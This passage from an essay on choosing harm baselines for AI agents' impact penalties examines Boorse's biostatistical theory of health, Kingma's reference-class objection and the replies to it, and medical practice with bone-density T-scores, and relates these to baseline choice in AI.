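at each step. $Y_t(a)$ is the outcome of action $a$, $X_t$ is the patient's current state, and $a'$ is a reference action. The probability is the harm rate, the share of patients in that state who do worse with $a$ than with $a'$. The formula has the same shape as an impact penalty, with $\beta$ as the scale and the harm rate in place of the deviation.

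In their opening example, four patients receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient does worse than with medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly records over five years. With $\beta = 5$, the penalty lowered the estimated harm rate from 0.268 to 0.081 and the estimated outcome from 6.06 to 5.11. The treatment choices recorded in the data did worse on both measures, with a harm rate of 0.383 and an outcome of 3.35. The harm figures depend on an assumption about how a patient's outcomes under two treatments are correlated, which no data can confirm. When they varied the correlation from 0 to 1, the harm rate at the same $\beta$ ranged from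 0.081 to 0.113.

The designer has to supply the baseline that harm is measured against. In the HIV test, the reference action was one of four groups of drug combinations, so "harm" meant doing worse than the patient would have on those drugs, not worse than without treatment or worse than a healthy person. Li and colleagues also allow the reference to come from an existing policy, which lets a hospital search for a policy safer than its present one. But if present practice serves some patients badly, the agent can serve them just as badly without penalty.

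Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, also take the default as given. They show that an observer can use an AI system's behaviour to infer a range for how much harm the system expects its own decisions to cause. They define that harm relative to a baseline decision, which the observer has to choose before calculating the range.

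## Boorse's account of health as species-typical functioning

When an outcome concerns someone's health, normal health is an obvious default for a definition of harm. Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory defines normal health without reference to anyone's values. On this theory, a person is healthy when every part of the body functions normally, with biology determining what the functions are and statistics determining what is normal.

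*Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) seeks a definition of health that isn't circular. Medicine traditionally defines health as the absence of disease, which explains nothing if a disease is just anything inconsistent with health. Boorse uses "disease" in a medical sense that is broader than everyday usage and covers injuries, birth defects and even drowning. Otherwise, someone could die of a gunshot wound and still count as perfectly healthy. His test cases are the conditions that medical reference works list as diseases, and he looks for a definition that would predict what is on the list.

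Simpler definitions of disease, as rarity or as pain, fail this test. Red hair is rare but healthy, while minor lung inflammation is a disease even though nearly everyone has it. Teething hurts but is normal, while cirrhosis of the liver can develop for years without discomfort.

### The four clauses

Boorse's definition has four clauses:

1. The reference class is a natural class of organisms that share one functional design, namely an age group of one sex of a species.
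2. A normal function of a part or process is the contribution it typically makes, in the statistical sense, to the survival and reproduction of individuals in that class.
3. A member of the class is healthy if each internal part is ready to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is a type of internal state that impairs health by lowering one or more functional abilities below typical efficiency.

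Boorse defines a function as a contribution to a goal. Organisms have goals in the sense that they adjust to changing conditions in ways that lead to the same result. These goals form a hierarchy. Cells make compounds that let a spider's muscles contract, the muscles let it spin a web, and the web helps it survive and reproduce. A part's function is what it contributes to the highest goals, survival and reproduction. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping typically keeps animals alive and the sound does not.

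The word "typically" excludes lucky accidents. If a squirrel avoids being run over because its tail gets caught in a crack, defence against cars is still not a function of squirrels' tails. Unlike accounts of function based on natural selection, the definition does not depend on why squirrels evolved tails.

Boorse concedes that biology doesn't fully determine an organism's highest goals. The same behaviour may help an individual, its genes, its species and its ecosystem, and biologists in different fields focus on different goals. He chose individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks use them. These two goals can conflict. Hausman's *Health and Functional Efficiency* (2014), a sympathetic reworking of the theory, mentions a female octopus that starves while tending her eggs. Removing her optic nerves can prolong her life but harm her eggs, and Hausman notes that Boorse's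 theory doesn't settle whether a trait with such mixed effects is pathological.

The typical functions of all an organism's parts make up what Boorse calls the species design. A textbook description of the frog is an example. It may not match any actual frog, because every frog is unusual or injured in some way, but biologists can derive it by averaging over a large sample. Traits with several common forms, such as eye colour, enter the design as alternatives, so brown and blue eyes are both normal. Differences of sex and age come in coordinated sets, so Boorse gives each sex and age group its own design. This is why a baby who cannot walk counts as healthy but an adult who cannot walk does not. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy*, disputes whether Boorse is justified in choosing these particular groups.

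Clause 3 requires readiness because many parts of the body work only on certain occasions. Blood clots after a wound, and people sweat when they are hot. If a person with haemophilia were cut, their blood would not clot properly, so Boorse counts the condition as a disease even if the person is never injured.

The clause also covers every part of the body, however small. A patch of skin without pigment counts as diseased because pigment normally absorbs ultraviolet light. In *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (Boorse, 2024), he stands by his earlier claim that even one dead cell is a trivial case of pathology, which implies that nobody is perfectly healthy.

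### Functional efficiency and the cut-off

Functional efficiency is how well a part performs its function, which may differ from how much it produces. The thyroid gland, for example, has to release the right amount of hormone for the body's current needs. Hausman gives the usual range for one of its hormones, thyroxine, as 46 to 120 micrograms per litre of blood serum. Levels above this range can cause weight loss and muscle weakness, and levels below it can cause fatigue and obesity. The gland's efficiency is therefore highest somewhere in the middle and falls as levels move away from it in either direction. Hausman points out that physiologists have to know this before they can compile statistics on efficiency, because the number of people at each hormone level doesn't show which levels serve the body best.

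Once we have a scale of efficiency, a part functions abnormally if it falls more than a certain distance below the average for the reference class:

$$e < \mu - c$$

Here $e$ is the part's efficiency, $\mu$ is the average efficiency in the reference class, and $c$ is the distance.

For example, suppose we could score how well kidneys remove waste from the blood. Among women in their thirties, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds score between 85 and 115. If $c$ is 30, the cut-off is 70. Anna scores 66, so she has a disease. Beth scores 74, which is in the low part of the normal range. Carla scores 140, which is further from the average than Anna's score, but she is healthy because only shortfalls count.

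The number of women with a disease depends heavily on $c$:

| Distance below the average | Cut-off score | Share of women below it | Does Anna (66) have a disease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 (2.5 standard deviations) | 62.5 | 0.6% | No |
| 30 (2 standard deviations) | 70 | 2.3% | Yes |
| 15 (1 standard deviation) | 85 | 15.9% | Yes |

Boorse says the choice of distance is a convention, as it is whenever people divide a continuous scale. He thinks the exact line seldom matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. That is plausible for kidney failure but doesn't help with Anna. Boorse (2023) argues in *Boundaries of Disease* that a level of function above the 25th percentile cannot be a disease in itself, because typical function must include at least the middle half of the group. The cut-off in the example therefore can't be higher than about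 90.

The ranges that medical laboratories publish for thousands of tests do not supply the missing cut-off. A laboratory usually tests apparently healthy people and takes the middle 95% of results as its range. Boorse (2022), in *The Meaning of Clinical Normality*, objects that this method places 5% of a healthy sample outside the range by design, and that no principle favours 5% over any other figure. A healthy person who takes 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the range. Many tests also measure function only indirectly. Creatinine, for example, is a waste product with no function of its own, and doctors measure it in the blood to check how well the kidneys are working.

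The cut-off could mark off either a fixed share of the population, such as the lowest 2.3%, or a fixed loss of efficiency. Hausman argues for the second reading, partly in answer to the philosopher Peter Schwartz, who had objected that some diseases are common. Suppose an infection lowers 10% of the women to scores between 40 and 60. If only the lowest 2.3% of women can have a disease, fewer than a quarter of the infected women have one. Now suppose there is no infection and the women's scores have a standard deviation of only 1. The lowest 2.3% then score below 98 and count as diseased, although their kidneys work nearly as well as everyone else's. A cut-off 30 points below the median would count all the infected women as diseased in the first case and none of the women in the second.

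It remains unclear how far a function must fall below normal to count as diseased. *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease* describes the practical danger that, if only human interests can fix the line, any somewhat low level of function is a potential disease. In a 1977 footnote, Boorse considered the suggestion that doctors set a stricter line for the functions they value more. He allowed that health might then depend on values in this minimal way, but offered the alternative of keeping the definition free of values and saying that doctors sometimes treat normal conditions.

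Hausman thinks the cut-off between healthy and unhealthy matters less than the degree of health. For example, Beth's kidneys are healthier than Anna's wherever the cut-off falls. Measuring health by degree is useful for impact penalties, which grow with the distance from the baseline.

The theory has no such ranking above the normal level. Boorse explains that all treatment of disease has the same goal, the species design, while improvements beyond it conflict with one another. An athlete cannot become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter their body allows. Choosing between improvements requires a judgement about which way of life is worth pursuing, and Boorse wants to keep such judgements out of the definition of health.

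### Hard cases

The theory's main evidence is that it sorts conditions much as medical textbooks do, including some that other definitions get wrong:

| Condition | Disease? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Haemophilia | Yes | Human blood typically clots |
| Inability to regrow a lost limb | No | Humans typically cannot do this |
| Diabetes controlled with insulin | Yes | Human bodies typically make insulin, and this one still doesn't make enough |
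| Past scurvy, now controlled with vitamin C | No | Human bodies typically do not make vitamin C, so nothing is missing |
| Partial colour blindness | Yes | Colour vision is below the human norm |
| Inability to smell carbon monoxide | No | Humans typically cannot smell it |
| Shortness | Usually not | Height varies continuously, and no function need be far below average |
| Cowpox during a smallpox epidemic | Yes | It impairs function, although it protects against smallpox |
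| Myopia that keeps someone out of the infantry | Yes | Distance vision is below the human norm, although the person benefits |

These verdicts are hard to explain by how bad each condition is. Boorse supposes that the inability to smell carbon monoxide kills more people each year than partial colour blindness does. Shortness may reduce someone's quality of life more than a minor allergy. Cowpox and myopia still count as diseases when they help someone, because Boorse judges the type of condition, whereas a condition's effects depend on the person's situation.

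As treatments for haemophilia improve, what would count as a cure has become a practical question. *Can hemophilia be cured?* presents the biostatistical theory as one of three theories of health that could inform the debate. By Boorse's standard, a patient who bleeds normally only because of regular injections still has the disease, as a diabetic on insulin does. A cure would have to restore the body's own ability to make the clotting factor.

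The theory also distinguishes people whose overall performance is the same. Suppose neither of two men can lift a heavy weight. One has ordinary muscles, and the other is a strong man weakened by Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands produce too little hormone. They may be equally limited in daily life, but only the second has a disease, because only he has a part working below the norm.

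Boorse does not count a risk of disease as a disease. In *Boundaries of Disease*, he cites a study in which eunuchs lived 13.5 years longer on average than other men under the same conditions. Testes evidently carry a risk, but they are normal parts of male anatomy. He makes the same point about high blood pressure and high cholesterol as medical bodies now define them. Those bodies set their thresholds partly by whether treatment lowers the risk of later disease, and sometimes by the cost of treatment. Boorse thinks such thresholds may be sensible grounds for treatment, but that they do not mark the boundary between health and disease.

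### Structural disorders, universal diseases and ageing

Boorse concedes that his definition leaves out some conditions that medical sources list as diseases, including structural disorders that impair no function, such as a missing earlobe or a minor deformity of the nose. He considers defining disease as abnormal structure instead, but an unusual structure can improve function as easily as impair it, and that definition would count both as disease. He leaves these cases as anomalies and suggests that some are listed only for convenience in record-keeping.

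Universal diseases are a larger problem. If nearly everyone has a condition, it is typical, so it seems to count as healthy under a statistical theory. The requirement that every part function normally solves some of these cases. Nearly everyone has tooth decay, but in different places. At any given spot on a tooth, most people's enamel is sound, so each cavity is a departure from the norm. This reasoning fails if a disease affects everyone in the same place, as lung irritation from air pollution might.

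Boorse added a clause on environmental injury so that conditions such as irritated lungs count as diseases even if everyone has them. In the revised definition, a disease is an internal state that either reduces a functional ability below typical efficiency or limits it because of "environmental agents". He called this addition more speculative than the rest of the theory. It relies on a distinction between external limits and those inherent in the organism, which Boorse accepts is a matter of degree. The revised definition also rules out a universal genetic disease, since a defect that everyone inherits is part of the species design.

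Hausman prefers instead to make perfect function the standard when people can readily attain it, as they can with teeth free of decay, even if few do. He also counts severe diarrhoea or paralysis as pathological no matter how common it is, as long as better functioning is not extremely rare. This covers more cases than Boorse's clause, but someone has to decide what counts as readily attainable.

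In 2023, Boorse gave another reason why everyone alive could share a disease. He explained that the reference class should include a significant stretch of the species' history, not only the present population. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two figures in a reading, averages about 145 at age 60 in modern Western societies, compared with an estimated 110 in prehistoric ones. Fewer than 1% of Westerners are below the prehistoric average. If pressure this high impairs some function, which Boorse considers uncertain, almost the whole present population could be below the human norm.

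Ageing remains difficult for Boorse's account because the reference class is an age group. Suppose kidney scores among women of 75 average 65, with a standard deviation of 12. A woman of 75 who scores 65 is typical for her age, so she has no kidney disease. Under the cut-off of 70 for women in their thirties, she and about two thirds of her age group would have kidney disease. In 1977 Boorse chose to compare people with their own age group because he took medicine to regard typical decline as normal, though he noted that some medical sources list it as disease. By the same reasoning, atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries that begins in everyone in childhood, counts as a disease only when the amount is excessive for the person's age.

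Doctors sometimes compare older patients with young adults rather than with people their own age. For example, they diagnose osteoporosis in a woman if her bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young women. By this standard, about 13% of American women aged 50 and over have osteoporosis, and another 43% have a milder deficit called osteopenia. Boorse thinks the use of this standard may be a sign that medicine is starting to treat ageing itself as pathological.

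He had already considered such a change in 2014, when he restated the theory in a reply to critics. He proposed taking young adults as the standard for all adults, so that declines after maturity would count as pathological. Otherwise the restatement changes little. Boorse defines health as the "total absence of pathological conditions", as quoted in *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*. He had first replaced "disease" with "pathological condition" in 1987 because the new term more naturally includes injuries and defects. In another small revision, described in *Normality in medicine*, a function now contributes to survival "or" reproduction instead of survival "and" reproduction. This makes clear that a womb has a function even though its owner can survive without it.

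### What the theory offers a designer of baselines

A designer can learn the species design from physiology without asking users what they want or expect. This also works for animals and for patients who cannot state a preference, such as infants. Boorse points out that biology determines what a healthy hen is like, even if the farmer would earn more from a different hen.

The standard also stays the same whatever the agent does, unlike a baseline of expected conduct. An agent that affected a very large number of people could shift it if the reference class included only people alive today. For example, a drug that lowered every woman's kidney score by 20 points would lower the average from 100 to 80 and the cut-off from 70 to 50, so no additional women would count as diseased. Boorse prevents this by using the species' history, and his clause on environmental injury would also count the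 damage as disease.

The anomalies matter less to a designer than to Boorse, who wanted to explain how medicine uses the word "disease". Schwartz (2014), in *Reframing the Disease Debate and Defending the Biostatistical Theory*, treats definitions of disease as proposals for how to use the word in future. A designer could adopt Boorse's theory as a proposal of this kind and choose, for example, the young adult standard for bones, but would have to justify that choice.

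Boorse holds that calling a condition a disease is a theoretical judgement, which does not imply that the condition is bad for the person or that anyone should treat it. He therefore distinguishes theoretical health, the absence of all disease, from practical health, roughly the absence of treatable illness. An illness is a disease serious enough to be somewhat incapacitating, so someone with athlete's foot and a few warts lacks theoretical health but is not ill.

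Whether a condition is a disease does not depend on whether doctors treat it. Typical diseases were still diseases when doctors could not cure them, as was the case for most of history. Doctors also perform cosmetic surgery and prescribe contraceptives for people who have no disease. In 2023 Boorse added that if a condition counted as a disease only when there was money to treat it, a government could abolish all disease by eliminating its health budget.

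A designer who wants an agent to act on Boorse's theory therefore needs a separate account of which departures from the norm matter. An agent that knew only the species design could work out that a contraceptive pill suppresses a normal function and that a mole is a minor skin defect, but not that many patients want the pill and don't mind the mole.

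## Whether the comparison group and environment can be chosen without values

The woman of 75 whose kidneys scored 65 is healthy if we compare her with other women of 75, but has a disease if we compare her with women in their thirties, even though her kidneys are the same. If facts alone determine what is healthy, as naturalists hold, they must also determine which comparison is right, but Kingma argues that they do not.

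### Kingma's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. On Boorse's theory, whether a condition is a disease depends on the reference class. For example, doctors generally consider a woman diseased if she has a level of testosterone that is normal for men. The theory can give this result only if men and women belong to separate classes.
2. Other classes would give other verdicts. Suppose liver function averages 100 in the general population, with a cut-off of 70, and averages 60 among very heavy drinkers, with a cut-off of 30. A heavy drinker who scores 50 has liver disease by the first standard and a healthy liver by the second.
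3. The theory therefore needs a rule that admits some classes and excludes others.
4. The rule can't exclude heavy drinkers on the grounds that their livers are diseased, because the definition of disease would then be circular. It can't appeal to values either, because Boorse claims to do without them.
5. No fact supplies such a rule.

Kingma concludes that the choice of reference classes is evaluative, and that Boorse's distinction between health and disease is therefore evaluative too.

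Most of the dispute is about step 5. Boorse says that a reference class must be "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". Kingma tries several readings of this phrase and finds that each one admits a class Boorse has to exclude, or excludes one he needs:

| What might make a class appropriate | Problem |
|---|---|
| It occurs in nature | So does the class of people with any given disease |
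| It is common | Queen bees are rare but surely form a class of their own, while short-sightedness is common |
| It is a natural kind | People with Down's syndrome share visible features with a genetic cause, just as men do |
| Its members are alike | Doctors can recognize genetic syndromes because the people who have them are alike |
| Its members have the defining trait innately | Huntington's disease is innate, whereas people acquire their age and some animals acquire their sex |
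| Natural selection maintains it | Selection also maintains sickle-cell anaemia, which is a disease |

Kingma imagines a rival theory, XST, which is the same as Boorse's except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with reproduction, judged by what is typical of all men. Boorse accepts this, but denies that it makes homosexuality bad or something to treat. On XST, homosexuality is healthy because it is typical of homosexual men, who form their own class. Whether it is a disease therefore depends on which theory is right, and Kingma argues that no fact determines which one is.

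Kingma also suggests how Boorse might reply, based on his earlier defence of survival and reproduction as the goals of organisms. People make an evaluative choice when they build a house of wood instead of concrete, but that doesn't make "wood" an evaluative concept. Similarly, people could have based medicine on a different distinction, but the one they chose may still be factual.

Kingma accepts this reply but thinks it leaves Boorse with the more modest claim that facts determine who is healthy once we have fixed the reference classes. The theory then can't settle a dispute about homosexuality, because the two sides disagree about which classes to use. This seems right, and it matters for anyone who hopes to use the theory in a disputed case.

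### Replies from naturalists

Boorse answered in 2014 with an analogy that Werkhoven describes and criticizes in *Health and Reference Classes* (2020). Suppose one theory defines a mare as an adult female horse, and another as an adult female mammal. On the second theory, a sow is a mare. We can reject it by looking at how people use the word, without consulting our values. Boorse thinks medical usage settles the choice of reference classes in the same way.

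Werkhoven objects that anyone who knows English knows that a mare is a horse, but someone can understand the word "disease" without knowing whether homosexuality is one. A critic could also say that medical usage reflects doctors' values. In Kingma's example, present usage agrees with XST rather than with Boorse, because the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of disorders in 1973.

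Werkhoven has a better answer to the charge of circularity. Philosophers test definitions of causation on clear cases of cause and effect, and nobody considers this circular. Boorse may likewise choose the classes that give the right results in clear cases of disease, as long as people can understand his definition without already knowing what a disease is. They can, because it uses terms such as "statistically typical" and "survival".

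If values determine which cases count as clear, they still enter the theory indirectly. Werkhoven denies that they do. People sometimes welcome a disease, as a couple with a large family and no contraception might welcome sterility, and they dislike many conditions that are not diseases, such as ugliness. These examples show that "disease" does not simply mean a condition people dislike, but values could still play a part in contested cases, where a designer would most want guidance.

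Werkhoven proposes a test for contested cases. If it makes sense to ask whether a condition is a disease, the condition can't define a reference class, because answering the question requires comparing people who have it with people who don't. To find out whether myopia is a disease, for example, we can't compare short-sighted people only with each other. The test excludes heavy drinking, Down's syndrome and sexual orientation as reference classes. Werkhoven thinks it allows species and sex, because it is odd to ask whether being a parrot or being a woman is a disease.

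Age is a harder case. Werkhoven admits that we can in a sense ask whether being a certain age is healthy, but thinks people don't usually ask this. Doctors and philosophers do ask whether ageing is a disease, though, so if we apply the test strictly, it excludes one of the classes Boorse needs.

Werkhoven's test also admits too many reference classes. Broadbent (2017), in *Health as a Secondary Property*, asks why reference classes should not depend on postcode or make of car. It makes no sense to ask whether a postcode is a disease, so the test does not exclude it. If most people in a mining town have scarred lungs, a reference class for that postcode would make scarred lungs normal. Werkhoven could reject such a class because it complicates the theory and gives the wrong result in a clear case, but those reasons are separate from the test.

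Wiśniewski (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, offers a rule that relies only on facts about survival and reproduction. A natural class is acceptable if the features its members share do not lower their prospects of survival or reproduction below the species' typical level. Heavy drinkers fail because drinking shortens their lives. Wiśniewski thinks age groups pass because the passage of time does not itself weaken the body.

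Kingma (2012), replying under the same title, gives several counterexamples:

- **Men:** In nearly all societies men die younger than women, so the rule excludes men as a class. If it excluded only features that shorten life considerably, it would admit people with colds.
- **People with glucose in their urine:** The glucose does not shorten their lives, but the diabetes that causes it does. If a feature must itself cause the harm for the rule to exclude it, diabetics can form a class under this other description.
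- **Newborns:** They die more often than older children and cannot reproduce. If the rule considers only a group's prospects, whatever their cause, it excludes newborns, although no one thinks being newborn is a disease.

These counterexamples seem to refute the rule as it stands. Boorse introduced reference classes because some groups have different prospects and are still healthy, so a rule based only on prospects will exclude some of the groups he wanted to include.

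*A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts of disease* (Hershenov, 2020) argues that naturalists can defend both Boorse's reference classes and his goals without circular reasoning, arbitrary choices or value judgements. A successful defence has to distinguish newborns from diabetics, which Wiśniewski's rule could not do.

*On the Limits of Kingma's Critique of Boorse's Bio-Statistical Theory* claims that Kingma's argument about uniformity commits a decomposition fallacy, a mistake in reasoning about a whole and its parts. One could add that Kingma tests "natural", "uniform" and "design" one at a time, whereas a class has to satisfy the whole phrase. People with Down's syndrome are alike in many ways, but perhaps they don't share a functional design of their own. This is a weakness in Kingma's argument, but Boorse would still have to explain, without mentioning disease,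 why men and women have two designs while people with and without Down's syndrome have one.

Even if the facts don't determine which reference classes to use, the choice need not depend on values. Broadbent agrees with Kingma that Boorse's choice of classes has no objective justification, but denies that this makes disease an evaluative concept. People could settle on a class by convention, as they did with the length of a metre. In *Naturalism about Health and Disease* (2014), Kingma separates how we measure dysfunction from how we justify measuring it that way. A doctor may therefore apply a purely factual test that others adopted for evaluative reasons. To find out whether they did, we have to look at how doctors choose reference classes.

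### How doctors choose reference classes for bone density

Boorse has said that rival concepts of health exist only in the minds of philosophers. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, disputes this by examining how doctors came to compare older women's bones with those of young women. Doctors express the comparison as a T-score:

$$T = \frac{\text{patient's bone density} - \text{average for young women}}{\text{standard deviation for young women}}$$

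A T-score of −2.5 or lower means osteoporosis. Suppose Ruth is 75 and has a bone density of 0.54 grams per square centimetre at the hip. With invented but plausible figures for the two groups, her scores are:

| Women Ruth is compared with | Average | Standard deviation | Ruth's score | Osteoporosis at a cut-off of −2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–29 | 0.85 | 0.12 | −2.6 | Yes |
| Aged 75 | 0.64 | 0.10 | −1.0 | No |

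About one in six women of Ruth's age would have thinner bones than she does. Her bones are within the normal range by Boorse's 1977 definition, but she has a disease by the standard doctors use.

Boorse's 2014 proposal to judge all adults by the standard of young adults would fit this practice. He thinks biology could justify it if old age turned out not to be a proper stage of human life, but notes that menopause would then count as pathological, which the medical profession doesn't seem ready to accept.

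But this suggestion can't explain how doctors diagnose older men. Since 2007, the World Health Organization has compared men aged 50 and over with white American women in their twenties, although older men don't belong in a class with young women on any theory of the stages of life. Suppose Tom, also 75, has a density of 0.57, and that young men average 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.14. His score is −2.6 compared with young men, which would mean osteoporosis, but only −2.3 compared with young women, which would not.

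Binney explains this by the risk of fracture. Men have larger bones, so the usual scans, which measure mass per area, show higher densities for them. But a man and a woman with the same measured density have about the same risk of breaking a bone. If doctors compared Tom with young men, they would diagnose osteoporosis in him but not in a woman with the same density and risk. Many doctors consider that unreasonable, so they use one reference class for both sexes.

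The T-score also lets doctors compare results from different manufacturers' scanners. These scanners give different readings for the same patient, and doctors can compare the readings only by relating each one to the average for young adults on the same type of machine.

The cut-off came from similar considerations. In 1994 the World Health Organization chose 2.5 standard deviations partly because this would include about 30% of postmenopausal women, which was close to their lifetime risk of a fracture. It also considered setting the cut-off two standard deviations above the average bone density of patients who had already had a fracture. Boorse defines disease by distance from what is typical, so this would have reversed his method by defining health by distance from the sick.

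Some doctors now want to diagnose osteoporosis from the risk of fracture itself. A calculator called FRAX estimates a patient's ten-year risk from bone density, age, smoking and other factors, using different models for different countries. An American guideline recommends treatment when the risk of a major fracture reaches 20%, whatever the patient's age. A British guideline used to set the threshold at the risk faced by women of the same age who had already had a fracture, which was 7% at 50 and 34% at 90. A woman of 90 with a risk of 25% would have qualified for treatment under the American guideline but not the British one. The British guideline now uses a fixed threshold of 20% from the age of 70.

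Boorse and Schwartz can reply that a high risk of fracture is not a disease, even if it is sensible to treat it. Binney answers that the main job of bone is to resist breaking, so fracture risk may be a better measure of its function than density. This answer is plausible for risk factors such as long-term steroid use, which weakens bone, but less so for those that mainly make people fall. It also doesn't explain why two people with equally strong bones should differ in health because they live in different countries.

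The evidence from children bears more directly on circularity. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (Binney, 2024) describes doctors who adjust children's reference classes for stage of puberty, bone age, body size and muscle mass as well as age and sex. Binney argues that they calibrate the classes to what they already know about health and disease. A small child's scan can show a low density only because the child is small, so comparing the child with others of the same size prevents a false diagnosis.

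However, the same kind of adjustment could hide a real problem. Endotext's *Osteoporosis and Bone Fragility in Children* lists delayed puberty as a cause of low bone density. If a 15-year-old boy's puberty is late, his bones may look normal compared with those of other boys at his stage of puberty, but comparing him with all 15-year-old boys may reveal the deficit that the delay has caused. Doctors choosing between these comparison groups have to decide whether they want to know if his bones suit his stage of development or if the delay has harmed them. Reference data for young people also have separate categories for Black and non-Black patients because Black youths have higher average densities, according to *Associations of ethnicity, skin tone, and genome-wide sequencing with bone mineral density* (2024).

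Binney's evidence weakens Boorse's appeal to medical usage. Doctors choose between reference classes, and for bone density they choose the one that helps them prevent fractures. But bone density is only one area of medicine, and Boorse could say that doctors there have confused disease with risk. He would then be correcting medical usage instead of describing it, and would need another reason to prefer his own classes.

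### Poisoned organs and harmful environments

A comparison also needs an environment. In 2010 Kingma presented naturalists with a dilemma about this, which Thorell (2021), in *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency*, explains with four cases. Carol's digestive system is:

- working at full capacity while she rests after a meal
- almost inactive because she has been fasting
- almost inactive because she is exercising
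- almost inactive because she has swallowed a poison that paralyses it

A digestive system can be inactive because of exercise or poisoning, but only the poisoned system is unhealthy. If we ignore the situation, we can't explain why inactivity is healthy during exercise. If we compare a poisoned person with other poisoned people, the person's inactive digestive system is typical, so it counts as healthy. A seminar paper from Stockholm University gives further examples of typical responses to a situation, such as liver failure after a paracetamol overdose and broken bones after violence.

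Hausman replied that Kingma had combined two questions. Losing the ability to digest may be a normal response to swallowing this poison, but lacking that ability is not normal. Boorse's definition of health requires only that a part be ready to work. Carol meets this requirement when she is fasting, because she could digest a meal if she ate one, but not when she is poisoned.

Hausman adds an account of the environments in which to judge these abilities. An environment stays roughly the same for an organism's whole life, whereas circumstances, such as a rainstorm or a heavy meal, change from minute to minute. An environment is a benchmark for a part of the organism if it is widespread, long-lasting and stable, and if the part makes a difference there. Complete darkness is not a benchmark for eyes because good eyes are no use in it.

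Benchmark environments explain why scurvy is a disease even where everyone has it. Humans can't thrive in a place without vitamin C, so it is not a benchmark, and we have to compare its inhabitants with people who get enough of the vitamin. The same reasoning applies to rickets where people lack vitamin D.

The definition leaves open how widespread and long-lasting an environment must be to serve as a benchmark. Hausman observes that in a place full of fast-food restaurants, someone with a mildly overactive thyroid may be healthier overall than someone with a normal one, because the condition causes weight loss. Such places are now widespread. If they last for another thousand years, they may become a benchmark, and a mildly overactive thyroid may become one of several healthy states. Researchers could find out how long these places have lasted, but not how long they must last to become a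 benchmark.

Hausman also allows preferences a limited role in comparing different defects. For example, no single scale covers both colour blindness and myopia, and Hausman expects aesthetic preferences and views about well-being to influence the comparisons people make. He regards these preferences as evidence about function, not as part of what health is, and expects this evidence to become less important as physiologists learn more.

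### Sleep, pregnancy and Thorell's account of efficiency

Kingma replied in 2016 that Hausman's answer fails for ordinary processes such as sleep and reproduction. A sleeping person can't catch a ball or follow a conversation, but most people in the reference class can do both when awake. A woman late in pregnancy can't run or lift as well as other women. Her joints are easier to injure, her immune system is less active in some respects, and her bladder holds less. If we compare her with all women her age, she counts as having many diseases. If we compare her only with other pregnant women, we need a reason not to compare the poisoned Carol only with other poisoned people.

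Thorell answers that a pregnant woman has the same dispositions as other women, who would also run less well if they were pregnant. Thorell defines a situation to include facts about the inside of the body, such as the presence of a foetus and hormone levels. Physiologists need such facts anyway, because stomach glands release acid in response to the hormone gastrin, which is released in response to food. The same answer would work for sleep, since everyone responds less when asleep.

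This account of dispositions is part of a new definition of efficiency. Thorell describes each function of a part by a table that gives the part's response in every possible situation. To assess a part, we imagine a standard body for the reference class and replace its table for that function with the patient's. We then compare life expectancies:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{L(\text{standard body with the patient's part})}{L(\text{standard body})}$$

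Here $L$ is the body's remaining life expectancy in years without medical treatment. Curt is 60 and has acute leukaemia, so his bone marrow makes too few blood cells. If the standard body's remaining life expectancy is 20 years, but would be only 0.2 years with marrow like Curt's, the efficiency of his marrow is 0.2 / 20 = 0.01. A part is pathological if its efficiency is at or below a threshold between 0 and 1. Thorell proposes a separate measure for reproduction.

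The standard body has the set of dispositions that gives the longest life among those that a significant share of the class could readily have had in common environments. A smoker's scarred lungs can't recover fully, but the smoker could have had unscarred lungs, so scarring does not become the standard even if most people smoke. This definition improves on Hausman's, which can be used to rank three hearts from best to worst but not to measure how much worse the third is than the second.

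However, Thorell's answer on pregnancy creates a difficulty with poison. If a foetus is part of the situation, a poison in the gut should be too. Suppose the poison paralyses Carol's digestion only while it is present and leaves no damage. Her table matches a healthy woman's, because anyone's digestion would stop with that poison inside. Her efficiency is 1, so she counts as healthy even though she can't digest food. Thorell assumes that the poison changes Carol's table, which is reasonable if it damages the gut. To handle the temporary poison, Thorell would need a rule that includes hormones in the situation but excludes toxins, without relying on the fact that toxins make people ill.

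Minor diseases such as partial colour blindness and athlete's foot barely shorten life, so the measure counts them as pathological only if the threshold is very close to 1. Thorell leaves the threshold to convention, along with three other choices: how different a possible life may be and still count as readily attainable, how large a share of the class is significant, and how likely a situation must be to count as common. Thorell also assumes that naturalists can define reference classes, and so does not answer Kingma's 2007 argument.

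### Reference classes and AI baselines

Boorse's formula does not determine which reference class to average over, just as an impact penalty does not determine which baseline state to compare an AI agent's effects with. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* raises Kingma's problem for judgements about unhealthy snoring. It is unclear which facts would allow a comparison with young adults but rule out one with people who have obesity, who are more likely to snore.

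Philosophers and AI researchers also reject candidates in the same way, by checking them against clear cases. Philosophers reject a reference class of heavy drinkers because it would make liver disease normal, and AI researchers reject the starting state baseline because it leads an agent to take a customer's sushi. Werkhoven's reply to the charge of circularity, that testing a definition on clear cases is legitimate, applies to both. It helps AI researchers less, because they need a baseline that also works for side effects nobody has thought of yet.

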